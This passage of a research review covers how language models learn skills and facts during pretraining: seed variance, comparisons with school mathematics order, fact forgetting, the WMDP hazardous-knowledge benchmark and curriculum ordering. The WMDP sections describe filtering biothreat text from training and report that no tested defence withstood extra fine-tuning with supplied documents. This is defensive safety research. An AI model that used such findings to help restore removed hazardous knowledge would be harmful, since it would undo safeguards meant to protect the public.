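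Other studies used smaller or fewer repeated runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores on many tests varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed, while HellaSwag scores were relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, with scores on a grammar test differing by up to 1.6 points between otherwise identical runs.

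These comparisons concern scores, so they don't show how much emergence times vary. Three runs are also too few to measure that variation well. If emergence times are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it with three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times it with ten.

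## Whether models follow the order in which people learn

Schools teach addition before division, and division before solving equations. If language models learned in the same order, testers could use a curriculum to guess which skills a model will gain next. In mathematics, checkpoints of open models follow the school order to some extent. But small models trained on a single kind of sum learned its digits in the reverse of the order that schools teach. A curriculum is also an order of teaching, which is not quite the same as an order of learning. Children learn most school mathematics when they are taught it, but when a model is trained on shuffled text, algebra can appear in the first batch.

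### School mathematics

Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman of Stanford University made the most direct comparison. They built MathCAMPS, a collection of problems for 44 narrow skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, a widely used set of US school standards. For example, one kindergarten skill is adding and subtracting within 5, and one eighth-grade skill is solving a pair of linear equations.

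A program writes each problem in symbols, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turns it into words. GPT-4 then translates the words back into symbols, and the researchers discard the problem if the answer has changed. When they checked a sample by hand, 208 of the 213 problems that had passed this filter matched the original symbols. Because the problems are new, a model can't have memorized them.

In tests on checkpoints of several open models, the order in which math skills appeared correlated with the order in which schools teach them. *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), an article from Ai2, the developer of the Olmo models, describes the sequence as simple arithmetic first and algebra later.

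With 44 skills, any correlation above about 0.3 is statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. A measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with true values from about 0.24 to 0.69. Grades are also a coarse scale, with only nine levels for the 44 skills.

An earlier analysis of Pythia 12B by the same team gives a more concrete picture:

| Point in training | Skills from MathCAMPS |
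|---|---|
| Step 28,000 (59 billion tokens) | Best at adding and subtracting within 5 (kindergarten) |
| Step 57,000 (120 billion tokens) | Best at the same skill, with 37% accuracy, and at two kinds of first-grade word problem |
| About halfway (150 billion tokens) | Starting to become proficient at squares, cubes and other whole-number powers (sixth grade) |

The start of this sequence matches the order taught in school, but the model then went from first-grade problems to a sixth-grade skill. Only seven of the 44 skills reached 30 percent accuracy by the end of training, so most of what schools teach between those grades never reached that level. The run provides little evidence about the order of the other 37 skills.

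The tests may explain part of the early order. Counting zero, there are only 42 possible sums and differences within 5, and a model that picks a number from 0 to 5 at random is right one time in six. Early in training, Pythia also often repeated the question instead of answering it, so its first scores partly reflect whether it had learned to respond at all. In later work, the researchers reduced a related problem by having a second language model look for the final answer in any response that a simple program had marked wrong.

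Finished models also find later grades harder. These are the average scores of 28 models released by 2024:

| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91% | 95% | 92% | 88% | 70% | 57% | 79% | 56% | 46% |

The rank correlation between a grade and its difficulty for the models is 0.90. The main exception is sixth grade, which includes powers and one-step equations. Its problems were much easier for the models than the fifth-grade problems, several of which involve fractions. Difficulty at the end of training isn't the same as order during training, but the two are hard to separate when a model never learns many of the skills. If those skills come mostly from the later grades, ranking them all last is enough to create a correlation with the school order.

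A model can also pass a school test without the skill a pupil would need to pass it. GPT-4o got 90 percent of one set of fraction problems right, but only 61 percent when it also had to answer follow-up questions, such as adding another fraction to the result. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, often restarted the whole calculation when multiplying by a third fraction instead of reusing its own correct answer.

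### Grammar in children and models

Before MathCAMPS, researchers had compared how models and children learn language. *Language acquisition* (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch, tested them throughout training on 96 tests of grammar and meaning, and compared the results with the speech of 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old. Like the children, the models learned skills in a systematic order, but only some of the stages were the same. The models also learned skills in parallel, with even the last ones they mastered improving from the first training steps.

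The comparison is indirect because the researchers measured the children by what they said and the models mostly by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two sentences. A child may recognize a correct question long before producing one, so some of the differences in order could come from the tests.

In *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues studied how children and a language model learn to use "the" and "a". They compared speech samples from four children at different ages with checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and found that the children and the model learned along different paths. This is a case study of four children and one small model, but it suggests that even when children and models learn grammatical skills in broadly the same order, that similarity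 can hide differences in how they learn each skill.

### Why small models learn to add from the left

*Shattered Compositionality* found a clear reversal of the school order in arithmetic. The researchers trained transformers with about 10 million parameters on sums of four numbers, each between 0 and 999, and measured the error on each digit of the answer. One of their examples is

$$349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740$$

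A pupil adds the units first and gets 20, writes 0 and carries 2. The tens then come to 14, so the pupil writes 4, carries 1 and continues leftward. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units.

The researchers tested whether this happened because the model writes the answer from left to right. They reversed the answers in the training data, so that 1740 became 0471. The model then had to produce the units first, and could have used each digit to work out the next, as a pupil does. It still learned the thousands digit first, and learning took longer overall.

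How much a model gains from a partial method helps explain why. In the example, the hundreds digits of the four numbers are 3, 1, 3 and 9, which add up to 16. The total must therefore lie between 1,600 and 1,996, whatever the other digits are, so its thousands digit is 1. The hundreds digits alone determine the thousands digit of the answer in 70 percent of such sums. Even a model that ignores the numbers and always answers 1 gets the thousands digit right about 46 percent of the time.

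A model can do no better than guessing the units digit of the sum until it uses the last digits of all four numbers. Suppose it has learned to add the last digits of the first three, 9, 2 and 2, which gives 13. The fourth number is equally likely to end in any digit from 0 to 9, so the answer is too. Because partial methods don't improve the model's predictions, training does little to move it toward the right rule. The parity tasks in earlier experiments were hard for the same reason.

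This also explains why the model learns the hundreds digit second. On its own, the hundreds digit is as unpredictable from any one of the four numbers as the units digit is. But when the total is between 1,000 and 1,999, the hundreds digit is 5 or more in 84 percent of cases if the first number is 900, and in 54 percent if it is 100. Once the model can predict the thousands digit, it can use this correlation to start learning the hundreds digit.

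*Shattered Compositionality* calls this process correlational matching, in which the model learns whichever statistical regularity is currently available rather than the procedure behind the data. The errors fit this description. The model's answers were scattered around the right total in roughly a bell curve that narrowed during training. The model was estimating the size of the sum increasingly precisely, although it was given only separate digits.

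A model that learns this way has to start from the top digit, which would explain why the models failed to learn the lower digits when the researchers replaced the top one with a random digit from 0 to 3. After 400,000 steps on reversed answers, twice as long as the original runs, the error on most of the lower digits was still around 90 percent, the rate for guessing. The pupil's method would still have worked, because the units, tens and hundreds digits in the answers were all correct, but the model didn't learn it. When the answers were in the usual order, the model learned the lower digits much later or not at all.

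A transformer can learn the units digit early if the rule for it is simple enough. The same researchers trained models to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, as in 345,901 × 8 = 2,767,208. The last digit of the product depends on only two input digits, here 1 and 8, so there are only 100 cases to learn. The models learned this digit quickly, while also learning the others from the highest down. This order differs from both the school order and its reverse, but we would expect it if models first learn whatever they can predict from a few digits or a rough estimate.

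These models were trained only on random arithmetic, with each digit as a separate token. Large language models are trained on far more small sums than large ones, and many use a single token for several digits, so they may learn digits in a different order. The researchers also found that modern language models make similar kinds of error, but errors in finished models don't show the order in which those models learned.

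### Division in a model trained on elementary-school text

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) found another departure from the school order in a much larger model. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of educational web text, after filtering out anything that US schools teach after fifth grade. For comparison, they trained an identical model on unfiltered text from the same source. In a separate collection of 6,000 more advanced passages, the filter let through only three with concepts that were really too advanced. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the filtered model answers that it is a cat with two faces.

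On MathCAMPS, the filtered model was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit ones, even though schools teach single-digit division first, as a prerequisite. The model trained on unfiltered text also departed from the order taught in school, so the filtering can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues tested finished models, so their result is limited evidence about the order in which the skills were learned. Accuracy on single-digit division may have started to rise first and then leveled off at a lower accuracy, in which case the order would depend on the threshold for counting a skill as learned. Determining which skill began to improve earlier would require testing checkpoints from training.

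The two sets of problems may also differ in other ways besides the length of the divisor. The Common Core's fourth-grade standard on one-digit divisors requires remainders as well as quotients, while its sixth-grade standard on dividing multi-digit numbers doesn't mention remainders. In the Stanford team's hand check, three of the five faulty problems that the filter had missed came from the fourth-grade standard. A model could score lower on the supposedly easier skill because its questions are more demanding or less clear.

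Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model with an advanced skill also has the elementary one. Li and colleagues add that neighboring standards sometimes cover the same operation and differ mainly in how fluently a pupil should perform it. That difference is useful to a teacher but may mean little for a language model.

### Why the school order can still fit

For much elementary material, the skills that schools teach earlier are also simpler and more common in text. Adding within 5 comes first in school, involves only a few dozen facts and uses numbers that are very common in text. Pythia could have learned it first for any of these reasons. Pairs of linear equations come late in school, take several steps to solve and are probably rare outside textbooks and homework sites. One would therefore expect a correlation with the curriculum even if models had nothing else in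 common with pupils.

Vocabulary gives some direct evidence of this overlap. Li and colleagues began their filtering with ratings of the age at which people learn each word. About 10 percent of the words in their source had no rating, so they estimated those ages from word frequency, relying on an earlier finding that the two are related. Chang and colleagues had found that language models also learn frequent tokens earlier. People and models could therefore learn many words in the same order simply because both encounter common words more often.

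Where the three orders differ, the models in these experiments didn't follow the school order. Schools teach pupils to add from the units because that makes carrying easy, but the transformers learned more easily by starting with a rough estimate of the total. Powers may be a similar case. Schools don't teach them until sixth grade, after years of multiplication, but a model can recall that 7² is 49 without multiplying. That could be why Pythia became reasonably good at powers while it still failed at most skills from the grades in between.

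MathCAMPS compares whole skills, such as adding within 20 and solving equations, while *Shattered Compositionality* examines the digits of a single answer within one skill. A model could therefore learn addition before algebra, as pupils do, and still learn the leftmost digits of a sum first.

Li and colleagues' two models provide causal evidence that the training text matters, since they differ only in their data. Their scores were close on elementary mathematics, but the gap widened with each later grade. On eighth-grade problems, the filtered model solved fewer than half as many as the other model, even when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem. Making the filtered model larger improved its elementary mathematics but barely changed its eighth-grade scores. It could still solve some sixth- and seventh-grade problems, probably because they resemble the arithmetic of earlier grades. But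 the filter removed almost all advanced material, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if that material were just rarer.

### How an experiment could separate the causes

Researchers could start with the checkpoints they already have. They would score every skill by how early a model learns it (*L*), how early schools teach it (*S*) and how common it is in the training data (*F*), and then compute the partial correlation between the first two:

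$$r_{LS \cdot F} = \frac{r_{LS} - r_{LF}\, r_{SF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{LF}^2)(1 - r_{SF}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation estimates how closely the learning order follows the school order among skills that are equally common. If the learning order has a correlation of 0.6 with the school order and 0.8 with frequency, and the school order has a correlation of 0.7 with frequency, the partial correlation is only 0.09. The apparent agreement with the school order would then be almost entirely due to frequency. However, if the frequency estimates are noisy, some partial correlation with the school order will remain even when frequency is the only cause.

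A better test would change the frequencies. Take two skills that schools teach in one order but that a network might find easier in the other, such as multiplying a large number by a single digit (around fourth grade) and squaring small numbers (sixth grade). Train the same model on three versions of the data, and the possible causes lead to different predictions:

| Training data | If the school order reflects real prerequisites | If simplicity decides | If frequency decides |
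|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills equally common | Multiplication first | Squares first | About the same time |
| Multiplication ten times as common | Multiplication first | Squares first | Multiplication first |
| Squares ten times as common | Multiplication first | Squares first | Squares first |

The most likely outcome is a mixture, which would still allow an estimate of the two skills' relative difficulty. In Minniti and colleagues' revision of the quanta theory, learning time is proportional to a skill's difficulty divided by its frequency. If the skills switch order when multiplication is four times as common as squares, then multiplication is about four times as difficult for that model. A fourth version of the data, with no multiplication of large numbers, would test whether learning it helps with squares. If the model learns squares just as quickly without it, the order used in school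 doesn't reflect a prerequisite in the measured sense.

The experiment would need dozens of pairs of skills, because one pair proves little. Grade numbers are a poor way to choose the pairs, since two skills from different grades may be unrelated. *Mathfish* (2024) offers a more useful way, with links that teaching experts have drawn between Common Core standards that build on one another, from kindergarten to twelfth grade. For example, one link leads from a fourth-grade standard on the value of digits to a fifth-grade standard that extends it. Researchers could compare linked pairs with unlinked pairs from the same grades.

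Researchers could build training data like that of *CurLL*, which consists of 23.4 billion tokens of synthetic text based on what children learn between the ages of 5 and 10. Its skill graph has more than 1,300 detailed indicators of what a learner can do, and because the text is synthetic, researchers could produce more or less of it for any skill. They would first have to correct the errors in the graph's prerequisites.

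The choice of tests would matter as much as the data. The tests for the two skills in a pair need answers of similar length that are about equally easy to guess by chance. Each version of the data would need perhaps ten training runs with different random seeds, and the analysis should cover only skills that the model learned in every run.

To compare models with children rather than with a curriculum, researchers would also need to know the order in which children learn. Hein and Diepold (2024) designed such a comparison for early number skills. Their model learns from video demonstrations with pictures and language, and its tasks come from a set of tests for young children. Educational psychologists have proposed learning paths for these skills and confirmed some of them by observation. Nobody has recorded a comparable path in people for most of the skills that language models learn, from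 copying strings to writing code.

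## When rare facts, including hazardous ones, are learned

Ordinary text gives a model constant practice at copying, grammar and small sums, but a long-tail fact, such as the year a village bridge opened, may appear in only ten documents out of hundreds of millions. If learning time were simply inversely proportional to a fact's frequency, as in the quanta hypothesis, a model would learn long-tail facts late. Experiments on forgetting suggest that it may never learn some of them, because the gain from one document can fade before the model sees another that contains the fact. Some of the technical knowledge that worries safety testers comes from specialist literature, so it matters whether that knowledge is also rare in the training data.

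### How a fact builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted invented facts into the pretraining of OLMo to watch the model learn them. (Chang, Tu and Bergen, who timed the learning of single tokens, are a different team.) GPT-4 wrote 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars. The researchers resumed training from published checkpoints and added the passages to the batches. The model saw 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical form, and the other 40 ten times in different words, with 100 steps between repeats. Training then continued on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

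The researchers tested each passage with 15 unfinished sentences. Five came from the passage word for word, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine several statements. The score was the log probability the model gave the right ending, which can rise long before the model would produce that ending.

The score jumped within a few steps of each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. The jump was largest for sentences repeated word for word and smallest for sentences that combined statements. The jump was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, so the model didn't get faster at learning facts over that range. A model late in training may know more facts mainly because it has seen more of them often enough.

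Chang and colleagues then measured *R*, the share of the total gain that was left *t* steps after its last peak. It fell along a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t) \approx 1 - a \log_{10} t$$

The paper calls this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps removes the same share, *a*, of the original gain. If *a* is 0.2, 80 percent of the gain is left after 10 steps, 60 percent after 100 and 40 percent after 1,000. Measured values of *a* for the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.14 to 0.26.

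The line reaches zero after 10 to the power 1/*a* steps. With *a* = 0.2, that is 100,000 steps, or about 420 billion tokens at OLMo's batch size. If the gap between exposures is longer than that, the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable gap the learnability threshold.

In practice, a fact can be out of reach well before that point. Suppose that each exposure adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, that the gains fade as above and add up, and that the model starts by giving the right answer a probability of 1 in 10,000. Just before each new exposure, the totals eventually level off at these values:

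| Gap between exposures | Left of the latest gain | Left of all gains together | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 40% | 8.4 | 45% |
| 10,000 steps | 20% | 0.69 | 0.02% |

The second fact is ten times rarer than the first, but the trained model gives its answer a probability more than 2,000 times lower. Longer training on the same mixture doesn't help, because the model loses earlier gains as fast as it makes new ones.

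The threshold is uncertain. Chang and colleagues' estimates of when the 7-billion-parameter model would completely forget a fact ranged from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, but they followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. If forgetting slows later, even very rare facts could accumulate. They also note that the threshold probably depends on how many related facts the data contain.

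### Facts in real training data

Tests on real facts suggest that models recall a fact better when it appears more often in the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as France and Paris. After 20 to 41 billion tokens, frequency was only weakly related to recall. By 125 billion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of recall was 0.95, and at 1.7 trillion it was 0.93.

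Frequency predicts recall of individual facts less well than those correlations suggest. For English, the best simple rule was to predict that the model knows any fact found in at least 108 documents, which was right for 82 percent of the facts. But the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so predicting that it knew every fact would have been almost as accurate.

The English facts were also mostly easy. Accuracy reached about 80 percent by 209 billion tokens and barely rose afterwards, so this test provides little evidence about facts that a model learns late.

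In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) could follow rarer facts more closely. They trained 12 models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after marking where the text refers to each person, place or thing. The marks include indirect references that a search for the name would miss, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The researchers could therefore look up the training steps in which a subject and an answer appeared together.

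Researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones. But it also learned 8 percent of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only 1 to 10 times in an interval, and forgot 5.2 percent of those whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times.

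If learning were simply a build-up of exposures, we wouldn't expect a model to forget a fact it keeps seeing. Part of the explanation may be that a model can forget only what it knows, and it knows more of the frequent facts. Some of the rare facts may also have been easy to guess, since a person's name can suggest a country, for example. A fact counted as learned after one right answer.

Wording may also affect whether a model learns a fact. Among facts with more than 1,000 joint mentions, those the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out, rather than with a pronoun or description in place of one. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether wording is the cause by replacing indirect mentions with names.

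The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning facts doesn't track the learning rate. But a low rate could help by slowing forgetting. In the experiment with invented facts, the model forgot repeated passages more slowly at 1.5 trillion tokens than earlier in training, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same learning rate at every checkpoint. The timing also varied by subject. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

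### Training a finished model on new facts

Forgetting is also a problem when developers update a finished model. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) trained three chat models on 9,171 recently revised Wikipedia articles, chosen to cover 100 people and places. After each pass through the articles, the models answered ten questions about each person or place. Perplexity fell steadily, while factual scores rose and fell. OLMo's average score peaked at 49 percent after the second pass, then declined. In a 100-pass run on the main articles, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's recall peaked between the third and fifth pass, then collapsed.

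Mousavi and colleagues report that the models barely learned about rarely mentioned people and places, while they repeatedly learned and forgot the common ones. This conclusion depends partly on their criterion, which counts a person or place as learned when the model scores at least 60 percent on questions about it. At OLMo's best checkpoint, the average score had risen by 9 points for the rare ones and by 7 for the common ones. The rare ones had started at 33 percent and the common ones at 49, so a similar gain brought fewer of the rare ones to 60 percent.

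The experiment is also a better guide to how models update their knowledge than to how they first learn it, because the models went over the same small collection repeatedly and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

### What makes a rare fact easier to learn

Rewording seems to help a model learn a fact, but the evidence is mixed. In the OLMo experiment, identical repeats raised scores more than reworded ones at first, but the model forgot them faster, and the two versions ended about level. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, rewording increased the estimated time until the model completely lost an exact sentence from 105 to 234 billion tokens, but slightly reduced it for paraphrased test sentences, from 95 to 87 billion. With a constant learning rate and smaller batches, rewording had no clear advantage.

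Larger models gain more from each exposure to a fact and keep that gain longer. For reworded passages tested with paraphrases, the 1-billion-parameter model would lose the gain completely after an estimated 22 billion tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model after 87 billion. Knowledge of a fact that appears every 50 billion tokens could therefore build up in the larger model but not in the smaller one. In the Wikipedia experiment, where the largest model had only 1 billion parameters, size mainly helped with facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages and made little difference to rarer ones.

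Chang and colleagues also cut the batch size to a sixteenth, which reduced the 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion, a 35-fold drop. A factor of 16 comes from each step covering a sixteenth as much text. The remaining factor of about two comes from faster forgetting per step.

Related knowledge can make up for missing examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that their model could answer some questions in Catalan and other languages even when the facts were rare in those languages. Most of these facts were common in English, and the model transferred them mainly early in pretraining. The effect was small and mostly limited to facts about named people, places and things, whose names often look alike in languages that share an alphabet. Counting documents in only one language can therefore underestimate how much evidence a model has for a fact.

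### What the WMDP benchmark measures

The standard public test of hazardous technical knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a proxy because it leaves out the most dangerous information. Experts wrote four-option questions about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, and removed any question they considered sensitive. The original paper reports 4,157 questions. The version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

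Li and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may still be unable to reason through the steps needed to cause harm. A low score is more informative, since a model without this knowledge probably couldn't help someone cause harm. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, they used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after training meant to remove the knowledge.

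Current models do well on the test. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models with downloadable weights scored 78 to 86 percent on the biology questions and 65 to 77 percent on chemistry.

Some of those points don't require hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored 50 to 55 percent. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), reviewers also judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions didn't test dangerous knowledge.

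O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the biology test. One keeps the 868 questions that at least one of the three models got wrong without seeing the question. The other hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer. Guessing scores 25 percent on both.

### Filtering hazardous text out of training

The same team tested what happens when most text relevant to biological threats is left out of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by 50 billion tokens of selected data during annealing. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The strong filter removed all flagged documents. Weaker filters passed them to a small language model and removed only those it classified as relevant. Every filter added less than 1 percent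 to the computation for training.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Strict multiple choice | Options hidden | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra weak | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On multiple choice it stayed 10 points above chance, perhaps because it could still rule out unlikely options. The general scores hardly changed. This is causal evidence that the missing knowledge came from the removed text, since the setup was otherwise the same. The knowledge was also concentrated in relatively few documents, as the extra weak filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong one but produced about three-fifths of the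 drop in the hidden-options score.

Filtering also made the knowledge slow to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred. Each document appeared only twice, so the build-up account would predict slow relearning. The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, and thinks an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power.

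Filtering protects only when a model has to rely on recall. When the prompt included a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model that can search the web may therefore not need to have learned the fact in training. None of the tested defenses withstood additional training combined with supplied documents.

Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical facts come from a small part of the data, while a model can produce toxic text without knowing any precise facts. Their own evidence is limited to one field, multiple-choice questions, and models weaker than other open models of the same size.

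### Whether hazardous facts are rare

The biology behind WMDP is not a rare subject. The extra weak filter removed about 3.9 million of the 410 million pretraining documents. If these were spread evenly, there would be one every 130,000 tokens, or about 32 in every batch. Some must be ordinary biology that the filter caught by mistake, since the team preferred to remove too much. But even if nine-tenths were mistakes, about three documents in every batch would cover the subject.

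Much of the material is also ordinary published science. Li and colleagues used PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, to collect the papers behind the biology questions. They add that some topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could easily find online. *ICCU* likewise describes the tested knowledge as overlapping substantially with normal pretraining data.

A subject can appear often in the training data while some facts within it appear rarely. In 500 billion tokens, a fact stated in 100 documents comes up every 5 billion tokens on average, or about every 1,200 steps at this batch size. A fact stated in ten documents comes up about every 12,000 steps. These gaps are close to those in the worked example, where the first fact became likely and the second did not. A model could therefore learn a field's textbook material and miss the details found in only a few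 papers.

Nobody has published counts of how many documents state each fact that WMDP tests, so it is unclear how many of these facts are long-tail. High scores suggest that current models have learned most of the public ones. The information that the experts withheld could be rarer, but WMDP scores can't show whether it is. The 122 withheld questions came up while the experts were writing the test, so they may not represent the most closely guarded knowledge.

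### Hazardous knowledge scores during training

No published study appears to track WMDP scores across the checkpoints of a training run. The closest thing to an emergence time comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained their unfiltered model until it passed 50 percent on the public biology test, which took 550 billion tokens. But the model scored 73 percent on the questions that other models could guess from the answer options and only 43 percent on the rest, so it never reached 50 percent on the stricter subset.

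EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the model's public page, also lists scores from before and after annealing in that run. The model's strict multiple-choice score rose from 38.3 to 43.0 percent. With the options hidden, its score rose from 36.1 to 36.3 percent, a difference of three questions.

The unfiltered model may therefore have improved more at answering multiple-choice questions than at biology. The strongly filtered model also gained 2 points on multiple choice during annealing, although the filter had removed the relevant documents from that stage too. Its score with the options hidden fell slightly. When O'Brien and colleagues separately trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, both gained about 2 points. Practice with the format could thus explain nearly half of the unfiltered model's 4.7-point gain.

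Two points can't show whether the knowledge arrived steadily, in jumps or mostly near the end. EleutherAI has released 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from annealing, so researchers could plot the full curve without training a new model. If they also counted the training documents relevant to each question, they could test whether the model learned the common facts first.

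## What happens when training data are put in a chosen order

When a model trains on shuffled text, the skills it learns early tend to be common, simple and useful for other skills, so it's hard to tell which of these properties made them come early. Researchers can get closer to the cause by training the same model on the same text in a different order. Any change in what the model learns first, or in what it can do at the end, must then come from the order or from chance.

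A curriculum, which usually runs from easy text to hard, could change the order in which a model learns skills, how quickly it learns them, or how well it finally performs them. Suppose a model normally learns plurals at 10 billion tokens and translation at 40 billion, and ends up translating 90 percent of words correctly. With a curriculum, it might learn translation at 8 billion tokens, before plurals. It might instead learn both skills in half as many tokens, with the same order and final accuracy. Or it might learn both at the usual times but end up translating 80 or 95 percent of words correctly.

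Curricula have a mixed record. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on a small amount of text resembling what a child encounters. Thirteen teams (41.9 percent) tried a curriculum, making it the most common approach. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most of these teams saw no consistent improvement. One entry, *CLIMB* (2023), tested three kinds of curriculum on ten million words and found only marginal gains on a few tasks.

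### Sorting Pythia's training text

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and used the same samples in every run. One set of models saw them in random order. The others saw them sorted from low to high on one of three scores: the average age at which people learn the words, the average frequency of the words, or the variety of verbs. The last score is

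$$\text{verb variation} = \frac{\text{number of different verbs}}{\sqrt{\text{total number of verbs}}}$$

so a sample with 100 verbs, 50 of them different, scores 5.

The final models differed mainly on a few grammar tests, which check whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability. One test covers clauses with a missing object, where "Ann saw the hat that Bill wore" is acceptable and "Ann saw what Bill wore the hat" is not. Another covers quantifiers, where "No guest ate more than five plums" is acceptable and "No guest ate at least five plums" is not.

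| Parameters | Missing object: random order | Missing object: verb variation | Quantifiers: random order | Quantifiers: word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 35.5% |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 43.8% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

Sorting by verb variation raised the first score by about 9 points on average, and sorting by frequency lowered the second by about 14. At 410 million parameters, both differences had the opposite sign. Sorting by age of acquisition had no consistent effect across the grammar tests.

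These figures probably overstate the effects, because Elgaar and Amiri selected the tests that showed the clearest differences out of a larger collection. The scores are also noisy. With random order, the quantifier score fell by 10 points between the two largest models, although larger models usually do better. The other two sorted orders also lowered the quantifier score on average, by 13 points for verb variation and 9 for age of acquisition, so the drop isn't specific to sorting by word frequency.

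The direction of sorting did matter. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order for a 31-million-parameter model, its average accuracy on eight general benchmarks was lower for most of training, and the late-training advantage over random order disappeared.

They also used weight statistics to divide the runs of their smallest models into five phases, much as van der Wal and colleagues had done for different seeds. The phases came in the same sequence under all four data orders, but the models spent different amounts of time in each. This suggests that sorting the data doesn't change the broad course of training. But the phases are based on weights rather than skills, so the models could still have learned individual skills in a different order.

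### Why the frequency order began with code

One might expect a frequency curriculum to start with common words, but this one started with rare ones. Each word's score is the logarithm of how often it occurs per billion words, and a sample's score is the average over its *N* words:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_{10}(\text{occurrences of } w_i \text{ per billion words})$$

A word that occurs once per thousand words scores 6, and one that occurs once per million scores 3. The software gives a 0 to any word missing from its reference list, which covers ordinary American English and omits most variable names, web addresses, numbers and foreign words. If half of the words in a piece of code are missing from the list and the rest average 6, the code scores 3, well below ordinary prose. Sorting from low to high therefore puts code, templates and tables first.

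Elgaar and Amiri sorted the samples in this direction because those with lower frequency scores were easier for the models to predict (the correlation between score and loss was 0.73). Code can be easy to predict even when its words are rare in speech, because it is full of repeated names and fixed syntax. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model benefits from seeing common words first.

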